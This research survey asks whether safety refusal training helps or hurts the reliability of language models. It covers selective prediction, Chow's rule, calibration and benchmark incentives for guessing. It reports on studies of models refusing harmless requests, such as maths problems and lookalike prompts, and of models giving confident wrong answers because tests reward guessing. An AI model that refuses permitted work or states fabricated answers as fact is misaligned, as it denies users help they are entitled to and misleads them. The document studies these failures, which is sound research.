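# Whether safety-oriented refusal training improves or degrades the reliability of language models

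## Two reasons for a model to decline, and what reliability means

Refusal training teaches a language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to turn down requests that could lead to harm. Developers also want these models to turn down questions they would get wrong. Researchers have mostly studied the two behaviours separately, so it is unclear whether training a model to refuse harmful requests makes it better or worse at declining questions it would get wrong. Nearly every public chatbot has gone through safety training, so a side effect on factual answers would also reach users who never ask for anything harmful.

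Two prompts from *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) illustrate two reasons for a model to decline. One asks for a tutorial on picking the lock of a front door. The other asks who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. A cautious model declines both, and may open both replies with the same apology. It declines the first because a burglar could use the answer, even though its training data may include plenty about locks. The second question is harmless, but the novel has no author, so any name the model gave would be made up. Changing a few words removes either reason to decline. Itai and colleagues pair the lock request with one for a weekly meal plan, and the question about the invented novel with one about *Pride and Prejudice*.

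A *safety refusal* is declining because an answer could cause harm or break a policy, while *knowledge abstention* is declining because the model lacks the knowledge to answer correctly. Requests with the same wording can call for either. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) build prompts from templates such as a request for someone's phone number. The model has nothing to report if the person is fictional, and it should not help if the person is real and the number is private. *Over-refusal* is declining a harmless request that the model should have answered.

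### Three grounds for abstention

*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) surveys research on abstention, which it defines as the refusal to answer a query, and groups the reasons for it into three categories. The first is a problem with the query, which may be ambiguous, lack context, or ask for something nobody could know, such as the fastest form of transport in 2050. The second is a gap in the model's knowledge. For example, a model may have too little information to give Christoph Schlingensief's occupation if his name rarely appeared in its training data. The third is a conflict with human values, which arises when an answer would compromise safety, privacy or fairness, or when the user treats the model as a person, for example by asking it to promise to keep a secret.

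The survey scores each of the three heads between 0 and 1. For a query x and a response y, a(x) measures how answerable the query is, c(x, y) how confident the model is in its response, and h(x, y) how well the query and the response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any score is 0, answers if all are 1, and otherwise follows a rule the designer chooses. This design is idealised, because a developer cannot set the three scores separately in an ordinary language model. The model produces a single string of text, and the same training shapes both its decision to decline and its wording, which makes a side effect possible.

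The grounds for declining are harder to separate than the scheme suggests. Itai and colleagues classify the question about *Starlight Reverie* as a matter of the model's knowledge, though the work is invented and no model or human could name its author. Schlingensief's occupation is a harder case, since the answer exists and some models can give it. A model could learn to decline questions about invented things and still guess wildly about obscure real ones.

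Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, also define these categories differently. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests abstention on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and most of its categories concern the question itself, such as false premises, matters of opinion and missing details. In its opening example, an owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. A poor score on such questions is a failure of reliability, but it does not show that the model misjudges what it knows.

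Wording is a poor guide to the ground. Wen and colleagues list five kinds of declining phrase:

- a statement that the model cannot assist
- a rebuttal of the query
- several perspectives with no preference among them
- a cautious answer with a disclaimer about risk
- an admission that the model lacks knowledge or certainty

A model that says only that it cannot assist could be declining on any of the three grounds. In part of their work, Son and colleagues count refusals with a program that looks for strings such as "I cannot" and "unfortunately". This measures how often a model declines, but the choice of prompts has to establish why.

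### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training starts with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict what comes next in massive amounts of varied text. The resulting *base model* has learned information about many subjects, but it continues text instead of following requests. *Post-training* covers everything after that and usually has three parts.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model on pairs of prompts and good responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that the model still learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one), but the text it predicts is now the response. If the response to a harmful prompt is a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse similar prompts politely.

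*Preference training* uses comparisons between responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to score responses as human judges would, then adjust the language model to earn higher scores. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. With either method, the model can learn that a refusal is better than a harmful answer, or that a helpful answer is better than a needless refusal.

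*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* replaces the learned judge with a mechanical check, which works well for mathematics and programming. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models from the Allen Institute for AI that were trained with a mathematics checker that gives 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise. A model that declines a problem therefore gets 0, the same as for a wrong answer.

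Developers add safety examples at different points in this sequence. Olmo 3's developers published all of its training data, so its safety examples can be counted. In the 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, prompts from three safety datasets make up about 90,000 of the 2.27 million fine-tuning examples, or 4%, and about 6% of the 200,000 preference prompts. The reinforcement-learning data has categories for mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, but no category for safety. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that gets its safety training in the later stages of reinforcement learning, where a judge scores responses against written principles. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes adding a stage with a learned reward model, partly because no earlier stage had checked final responses for harmful content.

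Datasets labeled "safety" can also cover more than harm. CoCoNot, one of Olmo 3's three safety datasets, supplies about a ninth of the safety prompts in the 7-billion-parameter model's fine-tuning mix. Wen and colleagues classify CoCoNot as a general abstention benchmark, and Kirichenko and colleagues take some of their uncertainty questions from it, including ones with false premises. If a model is better at admitting ignorance after such "safety" training, the training data may have included examples of doing so.

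Most of the change in safety can come early in post-training. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through their training stages on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the rate for the Instruct version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning, was 3.0%. It rose after DPO and fell partway back after reinforcement learning, to 3.9% in the finished model. The checkpoints differ in more than their safety examples, so the overall fall cannot be attributed to those examples alone. The same problem affects any comparison of a base model with a finished assistant. To isolate the effect of refusal training on factual answers, an experiment has to add or remove only the safety examples.

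### The measures of reliability

Kirichenko and colleagues expect a reliable model to answer with high accuracy and to decline questions it should not answer. A single number cannot measure both. Suppose a model is given 100 harmless factual questions with known answers. It answers 60 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and declines the other 20.

*Accuracy* is the share of all questions answered correctly, here 60%. *Coverage* is the share of all questions that the model answers, here 80%. *Selective accuracy* is the share of answered questions that the model gets right, here 60 out of 80, or 75%. *Selective risk* is the share it gets wrong, the remaining 25%. Wen and colleagues list selective accuracy under the name "reliable accuracy". It is the most relevant measure for a user deciding whether to trust an answer, but a model can inflate it by answering only the easiest questions, so it means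 little without coverage.

*Calibration* is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The confidence may be a number the model writes in its answer or one researchers compute from its token probabilities. If the model gave 90% confidence to each of its 80 answers, it would be overconfident by 15 percentage points, since only 75% are right. If it gave 75% to every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its confidence would not help identify the 20 errors.

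A *hallucination* is a false statement given as fact, and tests like this one use wrong answers as a proxy for it. Published hallucination rates differ partly because their denominators differ. The same 20 wrong answers are 20% of all questions, 25% of the answered ones and 50% of the 40 the model did not get right. All three figures are legitimate, and they can move in different directions when a model declines more often.

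Another measure gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a declined question and −λ for a wrong one, where λ is the *error penalty*. On this measure the model scores 60 − 20λ. At λ = 1 that is 40, which matches what Wen and colleagues call effective reliability, the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. At λ = 3 the score is zero, the same as for a model that declines everything. The best rule for when to decline depends on λ.

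None of this shows whether the model chose the right 20 questions to decline. Wen and colleagues also list an over-conservativeness score, the share of questions a model should answer but declines. The score relies on a human label for each question. Since all 100 questions here have answers, it would count all 20 declined questions as faults, including those the model would have got wrong. For knowledge abstention, the label has to depend on the model, because declining is right when the answer it would otherwise have given is false. Finding that out requires testing the same question again.

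### A testable question

Researchers can put the same harmless factual questions to versions of a model from before and after safety tuning, and pick out those that the earlier version answers and the later one declines. They can then check whether these added refusals fall on questions the model would have got wrong.

Added refusals lower selective risk only if the share of wrong answers among those withheld is higher than the earlier model's selective risk. Suppose the tuned model withholds R of the 80 answers, W of them wrong, and leaves the others unchanged. Its selective risk goes from 20/80 to (20 − W)/(80 − R), which is lower exactly when W/R is greater than one quarter. If the refusals were random, on average a quarter of the withheld answers would be wrong and selective accuracy would stay the same. The table shows the results for 20 added refusals.

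| Where the 20 added refusals fall | Right / wrong / declined | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those not answered correctly | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before tuning) | 60 / 20 / 20 | 80% | 75% | 20% | 50% | 40 |
| Only on wrong answers | 60 / 0 / 40 | 60% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Blindly | 45 / 15 / 40 | 60% | 75% | 15% | 27% | 30 |
| Only on right answers | 40 / 20 / 40 | 60% | 67% | 20% | 33% | 20 |

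In the bottom row, the model declines 20 questions it previously answered correctly and still gives all its wrong answers. Its hallucination rate, measured as the share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly, nevertheless falls from 50% to 33%. Blind refusal lowers this rate even further, and also lowers the share of wrong answers among all questions. A fall in either rate after safety tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at recognising its own errors.

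Real data are more complicated than the table because tuning can also turn a right answer into a wrong one without any refusal. A full record therefore needs all nine combinations of right, wrong and declined before and after tuning. Researchers also have to decide whether a model has declined when it says it cannot answer and then offers a guess. Kirichenko and colleagues use another language model to judge this, and its labels matched human labels on 88% of a checked sample. With that error rate, a change of two or three percentage points in the share of declined questions could come from the judge's mistakes.

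Published results often don't break down a model's replies in enough detail to show how safety training affects reliability. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), which covers safety training by reinforcement learning on a 4-billion-parameter model, reports safety and refusal rates alongside scores in mathematics, coding and science. The accuracy scores would reveal a general loss of ability, but they count declined questions and wrong answers alike. Son and colleagues provide more detail for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, giving the shares of correct, incorrect and refused replies to factual questions before and after safety tuning. Readers can use these shares to calculate selective accuracy and coverage, but can't tell which individual questions moved from one category to another.

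## When declining makes the remaining answers more accurate

When a model declines some questions, its accuracy on the rest may rise, fall, or stay the same. The theory of *selective prediction* describes when each happens. This theory long predates language models. C. K. Chow was studying machines that could reject an input in 1957.

### Answering and declining as two functions

A *selective predictor* is a pair of functions (f, g). For a question x, f(x) is the answer, and g(x) is 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it declines. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, write the coverage and selective risk of such a pair as follows:

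coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over all questions, y is the correct answer, and ℓ is the loss, which for factual questions can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g(x) removes the declined questions from the total, and dividing by coverage turns the total into an average over the answered questions.

In practice, g usually compares an uncertainty score with a cut-off. For multiple-choice questions, *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives its chosen option, and the system declines when this score exceeds the cut-off. Each cut-off gives one coverage value and one selective risk value. Plotting risk against coverage for every cut-off gives the *risk–coverage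 curve*.

Geifman and El-Yaniv's results for an image classifier are an example of a good curve. The classifier sorted small photographs into ten categories, and its confidence was the highest probability it gave to any category. It mislabelled 6.79% of the images when it had to label them all. When it could skip the 10% it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell to 2.89%, and when it could skip 30%, the rate fell to 0.42%. If confidence had been unrelated to error, the curve would have been flat at 6.79%.

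The area under the risk-coverage curve summarises the curve in one number. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret this area as the expected selective risk when the target coverage is picked at random. A smaller area is better, but a model that makes fewer errors overall will tend to have a smaller area even if it is no better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

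### Chow's rule

Where to put the cut-off depends on the error penalty λ, also called the *error cost*. With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for declining, as before, an answer that has probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

This is zero or more when p, the model's chance of being right, is at least λ/(1 + λ). The model should therefore answer at or above that threshold and decline below it. This is known as Chow's rule, after the cost-based model Chow published in 1970.

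| Error cost λ | Answer if p is at least | Expected score for an answer with p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

The same rule appears on several scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − τ points for a right answer and −τ for a wrong one, which at τ = 0.85 means 0.15 and −0.85. Dividing both by 0.15 gives the scale used here, with λ at about 5.7. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives no points for a wrong answer and partial credit for declining. A credit of 0.75 leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 3.

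Declining can also inconvenience users, who have to look elsewhere for an answer. *The ACUTE Protocol* (Subramani, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) gives a general formula with separate values for four outcomes: trusting a right answer, trusting a wrong one, withholding a right one and withholding a wrong one. If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses λ points and declining loses c points, the formula puts the confidence threshold for answering at (λ − c)/(1 + λ). With λ = 3, raising c from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. A developer who worries about unhelpful refusals should therefore accept more wrong answers than one who assigns no penalty to declining.

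Developers who would rather not assign a penalty to errors can instead set the highest selective risk they will accept and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the risk. Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal in both of these cases and when errors do carry a penalty. The model gives the best available answer when its expected loss is below some threshold and declines when it is above. The cases differ only in the threshold and in whether questions that fall exactly on it are decided at random.

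Chow's rule determines whether a model should answer given p, its probability of being correct, but doesn't provide a way to estimate p. A model that misjudges p can decline the wrong questions even when the penalty is set correctly.

### Declining has to track error

Let C be 1 if the answer the model would give is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let A be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it declines. Selective accuracy is E[CA]/E[A], the share of questions answered correctly divided by coverage. By the definition of covariance, E[CA] = E[C]E[A] + Cov(C, A). Dividing by E[A] gives

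selective accuracy = overall accuracy + Cov(C, A) / coverage

Overall accuracy here means E[C], the share of questions the model would get right if it answered all of them. The share it does answer correctly is lower whenever it withholds a right answer.

Declining makes the remaining answers more accurate only if the model answers more often when it would be right, so that the covariance between answering and being right is positive. The covariance is negative if the model answers more often when it would be wrong, and zero if answering is unrelated to being right.

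If a model that would answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly declines 200 of the 1,000 at random, it will withhold on average 140 right answers and 60 wrong ones. The table compares this model with one that mostly declines questions it would get wrong and one that mostly declines questions it would get right.

| Which 200 it declines | Withheld: right / wrong | Given: right / wrong | Cov(C, A) | Selective accuracy | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
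|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (answers everything) | 0 / 0 | 700 / 300 | 0 | 70% | 700 | 400 | −200 |
| At random | 140 / 60 | 560 / 240 | 0 | 70% | 560 | 320 | −160 |
| Mostly errors | 40 / 160 | 660 / 140 | +0.10 | 82.5% | 660 | 520 | 240 |
| Mostly right answers | 180 / 20 | 520 / 280 | −0.04 | 65% | 520 | 240 | −320 |

In the third row, for example, the model answers 66% of all questions correctly. If declining were unrelated to error, it would answer 70% × 80% = 56% correctly. Dividing the difference of 10 percentage points by the coverage of 0.8 gives the gain of 12.5 percentage points.

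The scores can mislead in both directions. At λ = 0, which is an ordinary accuracy test, every kind of declining loses points, even the kind that removes four errors for each right answer. Under a heavy penalty, a higher score may only mean that the model answers fewer questions. At λ = 3, random declining raises the score from −200 to −160 because the model is right 70% of the time, below the 75% threshold, so its average answer loses points.

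Under the identity, safety training could also affect selective accuracy in two ways. It could change the answers themselves, and so overall accuracy, or it could change which questions the model declines, and so the covariance. A safety refusal depends on the harm an answer could do, and this definition doesn't link harm to error, so only experiments can determine the sign of the covariance. If a model knows a great deal about locks and poisons and declines questions about them, it withholds mostly right answers. If it knows little about those topics, the same refusals will improve its selective accuracy by coincidence.

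A model can also decline about the right number of problems but choose the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before trying a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics problem as solvable if at least one of five attempts was right. After fine-tuning on explanations from a stronger model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chose to solve 82.4% of the problems, close to the 81.8% it could solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were right, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem.

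The model's choices were still better than chance. Its figures imply that it could solve about 87% of the problems it kept, compared with 82% of the whole set, so the covariance between keeping a problem and being able to solve it was positive. A version that Yang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning made the right decision 87.8% of the time.

An average over all questions can also hide groups of questions with different results. Salem and colleagues tested a standard method that uses labelled examples to pick a cut-off that keeps average selective risk within a set limit. They ran it on multiple-choice questions with open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. When the mix of question groups shifted, selective risk exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. A refusal habit that looks harmless on a general quiz could likewise worsen answers in medicine or chemistry, where questions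 are more likely to resemble dangerous ones.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is different from *ranking*, which is whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Chow's rule needs calibration because it compares confidence with a fixed number. The risk–coverage curve depends only on the ranking, because it comes from declining the least confident answers first. Franc and colleagues point out that any score that puts the questions in the right order is enough to build the best strategy, given the right cut-off.

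Suppose the model from the previous example gives only three levels of confidence:

| Questions | Right answers | Original confidence | Rescaled confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 99% | 90% |
| 300 | 180 | 95% | 60% |
| 200 | 70 | 90% | 35% |

The model's original confidence averages 96%, but it is right 70% of the time. Replacing the confidence levels of 99%, 95% and 90% with each group's actual accuracy (90%, 60% and 35%) makes the calibration perfect. The groups stay in the same order, so the risk–coverage curve doesn't change. With either set of numbers, selective accuracy is 90% if the model answers only the top group, about 79% if it answers the top two, and 70% if it answers everything.

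Rescaling does change which questions the model answers under a fixed threshold. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, and all the original confidences are above it, so the model answers everything and scores −200. With the rescaled confidences, it answers only the top group and scores 450 − 3 × 50 = 300. The original confidences already ranked the answers usefully but were poorly calibrated, and a simple rescaling was enough to make the threshold work.

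The reverse problem, good calibration without ranking, has no such remedy, because if every answer gets the same confidence, no rescaling can separate the right ones from the wrong ones. Subramani and colleagues show that the usual measure, *expected calibration error*, handles this case badly. It groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. If a model is right half the time, giving every answer 50% confidence produces a perfect error of 0, the same as an oracle that gives 100% to every right answer and 0% to every wrong one. An estimator that gives 75% to right answers and 25% to wrong ones gets a worse error, 0.25, although any cut-off between those values would separate the answers perfectly.

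Kalai and colleagues draw a related distinction between calibration and hallucination. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has no calibration error, but it still gives the user a false statement every time.

Training can change a model's calibration while hardly changing how well its confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, compared four open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters before and after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, overconfidence rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points while accuracy hardly changed. Moon then rescaled the confidences of each version with a single fitted number, its *temperature*. After rescaling, the versions from before and after preference training had nearly the same calibration error and nearly the same ranking score, which is the chance that a random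 right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. A rise in overconfidence is therefore poor evidence that a model has lost its ability to tell good answers from bad.

### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models set λ to zero, and at that value Chow's rule is to answer every question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them then at OpenAI, argue in the influential preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this helps explain why models keep making things up.

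Kalai and colleagues start their argument with pre-training. Some facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. In a simplified setting, they prove that a well-calibrated base model's error rate should be roughly at least the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. Later training can still teach the model to say "I don't know", so hallucination isn't inevitable in a finished assistant.

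If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, declining is never the best choice, however uncertain the model is, because some answer always has a chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model as judge, and under its instructions the judge could rate an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

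Finally, they argue that developers choose models, data and methods by these scores, so guessing persists in the finished product. This last step is plausible, but their evidence for it is indirect. They show that the tests favour guessing, but have not trained a model under different scoring to see whether it guesses less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, claims only that tests encourage guessing, not that they directly cause hallucinations. Some training creates the incentive more directly. The mathematics checker for Olmo 3 gives a declined problem zero, the same score as a wrong answer.

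A comparison of two OpenAI models in the 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, shows how much the scoring matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, the results were:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective accuracy | Right when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 43% | 21.8% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 21% | 20.2% |

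On plain accuracy, o4-mini beats GPT-5-mini, but it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini stopped declining and was slightly more accurate than o4-mini. Its accuracy in that run, about 22%, is an estimate of its overall accuracy. When it was free to decline, its selective accuracy was 43%. The covariance term therefore added about 21 percentage points, because GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong.

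Kalai and colleagues propose that test prompts include a *confidence target*, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. This reverses Chow's rule by choosing the threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. Targets of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9. (The preprint mistakenly gives the second penalty as 2.) They want these instructions added to established tests, such as the programming test SWE-bench, since a separate hallucination test would have little influence compared with a leaderboard that rewards guessing. Developers can also use the same scores as rewards in training, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes.

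The *Nature* paper tests "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the prompt, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers added a simple safeguard that made each model answer twice and decline if its answers disagreed. Without stated scoring, the safeguard lowered the accuracy of all four models, with Gemini's falling from 71% to 61%. At a penalty of λ = 1, it raised all four scores, and GPT-5's went from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that removed many errors. With an open rubric, the safeguard raised the scores at every penalty tested, including zero, where the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

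In the experiment, the models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge limits to the proposal. People rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a test without one is closer to ordinary use. A single penalty also applies equally to all errors, even though a wrong capacity limit for a lift matters more than a made-up acronym.

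### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Confidence targets measure good judgement only if models respond to the number. Moon tested this with short factual questions on twelve versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With a 75% target, the models declined 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. A higher target should make models decline more often, but raising it from 50% to 90% lowered the share they declined by less than one percentage point with that line and by 5.5 points without it.

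The models refused so often that their results could differ little between the 50% and 90% targets, but other results point the same way. Moon also told the models the probability p that a given answer was right, so they didn't have to estimate it, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the target, the models averaged 0.04. Two 14-billion-parameter models scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31, but hardly adjusted to the target when deciding whether to give their own answers.

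These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* paper, which did respond to the target, so the results limit the proposal without refuting it. If one line in a prompt can change the refusal rate by 71 percentage points, any comparison of a model before and after safety tuning has to use identical wording. Even then, tuning may have changed how the model reacts to that wording.

Another approach is to let a program decide whether to give the model's answer. Moon made each model answer every question, asked it separately whether its answer was correct, and converted the reply into a probability using questions with known answers. A program then applied the threshold to that probability. Without the threshold, the models would have been right on about 47% of the questions on average. At a target of 50%, the program let through 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. At 75%,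 it let through 17%, and 82% of those were right. The models' self-assessments therefore contained information about their errors, even though the stated target barely affected the models' own decisions about whether to answer.

The program's advantage at the 50% target probably came from answering many more questions, since Moon found no clear evidence that it chose better ones than the models did with the "I abstain" line. The advantage also depended on the questions used to set up the program. When Moon fitted the conversion on the trivia set TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the program let through 29% of the answers at a target of 75%. Too many of those answers were wrong, and the program scored worse than it would have by declining every question.

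## What a model learns from safety refusal examples

What a model learns from its refusal examples affects whether its safety refusals fall on questions it would get wrong. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) built an early open dataset for safety tuning. One of its 2,000 training pairs contains a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house. The response, generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, contains an apology, a refusal to give information that goes against the law, and an offer to help with something legal. Bianchi and colleagues mixed pairs like this one with 20,000 ordinary instructions and fine-tuned open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the mixture.

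Fine-tuning lowers the following loss, where x is the request, y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response, and π is the probability the model gives to each token:

loss = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Before training, the model might give a high probability to "Sure" as the first word of its reply to the burglary request. The update makes "I'm" more likely after that request, "sorry" more likely after "I'm", and so on through the response. The first few tokens matter most, because once a reply opens with an apology, the rest of a refusal is the most likely continuation.

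This calculation doesn't depend on what the model knows about burglary. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the refusal without checking what the model being trained would have said, and a model that knew nothing about locks would have received the same pair. Examples that teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer would have to differ from one model to the next. Safety tuning therefore doesn't reward a positive covariance between answering and being right. It can change that covariance only through side effects, such as refusals that spread to other questions.

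The reasons given in refusals also have little to do with knowledge. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by their stated reason and finds that most of these reasons are ethical. Only 6% of refusals cite a policy, and 1% cite the model's lack of capacity.

### How refusal spreads to harmless requests

A model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one prompt changes its responses to others. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, describe this with an equation from research on learning dynamics. After one small training step on a prompt x with target y, the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply to another prompt x′ change by approximately

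Δ log π(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

Here η is the learning rate, and G is the gap between the model's current prediction for x and the target. K measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts, by comparing how its outputs for each depend on the weights. A converts the change in the model's raw scores into a change in log-probabilities. Learning to refuse x also makes refusal more likely on x′ if K is large, but has little effect on x′ if K is near zero. G shrinks as the model learns to refuse x, so each refusal example should have its largest effect early in training.

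Lu and colleagues fine-tuned three open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 20,000 ordinary pairs and 1,000 refusals. They estimated K for small samples of harmful prompts, ordinary prompts, and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a running Python program. Similarity between the harmful prompts and the lookalikes was high from the start of training and hardly changed. This suggests that the models already treated the two kinds of prompt alike after pre-training, and that ordinary safety tuning did not separate them. After training, all three models refused more than 20% of the lookalikes.

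Refusal also became more likely on prompts that didn't resemble harmful ones. Lu and colleagues tracked the total probability that the smallest model gave to a list of stock refusal phrases. For one request, to describe how a hurricane forms, this probability reached about 10% in the early and middle phases of training, although the model still answered. It also rose sharply across 300 ordinary prompts. The list includes "I do not have access to", so the measure doesn't fully separate safety refusals from admissions of ignorance.

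Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, trace the problem to harmless wording inside harmful requests. In one of their examples, a user asks for help making a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception is harmful, but the training pair also links refusal to "Can you help me" and to making a video. Xue and colleagues call such cues *refusal triggers*. To test the idea, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from the training requests and keep everything else. A request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one to open the cabinet legally and retrieve them.

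Xue and colleagues then gave the cleaned requests to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model whose earlier safety training had been undone. The model refused 3.6% of them before new safety tuning and 71% afterwards, even though the training mix included ordinary examples. When they rewrote the requests to share less and less with the originals, the rate fell to 45%, as one would expect if refusal spreads by similarity.

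The two accounts are compatible but lead to different remedies. Xue and colleagues change the data by pairing the cleaned requests with helpful answers. In one test, they tuned the Llama model on refusals plus about 22,000 ordinary instructions, and it then refused 95.75% of grade-school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. With 248 cleaned requests in place of the ordinary instructions, it refused 0.99%, but the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. When trained with reinforcement learning instead, the model refused none of the mathematics problems with either dataset.

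Lu and colleagues had less success with added data. Adding 250 lookalike prompts with helpful answers to the training mix clearly reduced refusals on one hard set of harmless prompts for only one of their three models. The lookalikes came from a separate test set, so they may have matched the harmful training requests less closely than Xue and colleagues' cleaned versions did. Lu and colleagues got better results by first training the model's middle layers to represent harmful prompts and lookalikes differently, which raised the share of the hard set that Llama 3 answered from 59% to 85%. However, Llama 3's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test on which it could not refuse, fell from 45% to 39%, so a method that reduces over-refusal can also lower factual accuracy.

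Models can also generalize refusal too little. Bianchi and colleagues trained some models to refuse harmful questions, such as how to break into a house, and others to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions. The models trained only on questions complied more often with harmful instructions.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with harmful ones. They are divided equally among ten types, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), violence in video games, and questions about historical atrocities. The paper also includes 200 unsafe counterparts to identify models that comply with everything.

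Llama 2's 70-billion-parameter chat model, with its original system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6%. Röttger and colleagues attribute the refusals to *lexical overfitting*, in which the model reacts to a word like "kill" instead of the meaning of the whole sentence. They could not check this against the training data because Meta had not published it, but the later experiments on refusal triggers support their explanation.

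XSTest's annotators counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if the answer was false, so a model that gave the wrong date of birth for Queen Elizabeth II would pass. One type of prompt that does involve knowledge asks for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. For these prompts, the annotators also accepted replies that pointed out that the question had no sensible answer. GPT-4 fully refused 52% of them, mostly by saying only that it couldn't assist, so it apparently wasn't refusing because the questions had no answer.

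*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote harmful requests in ten categories and rewrote each as five prompts meant to be harmless. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 harmless prompts, plus 600 harmful ones for comparison. A hard subset contains about 1,000 prompts that several leading models refused, so high refusal rates on it partly reflect that selection.

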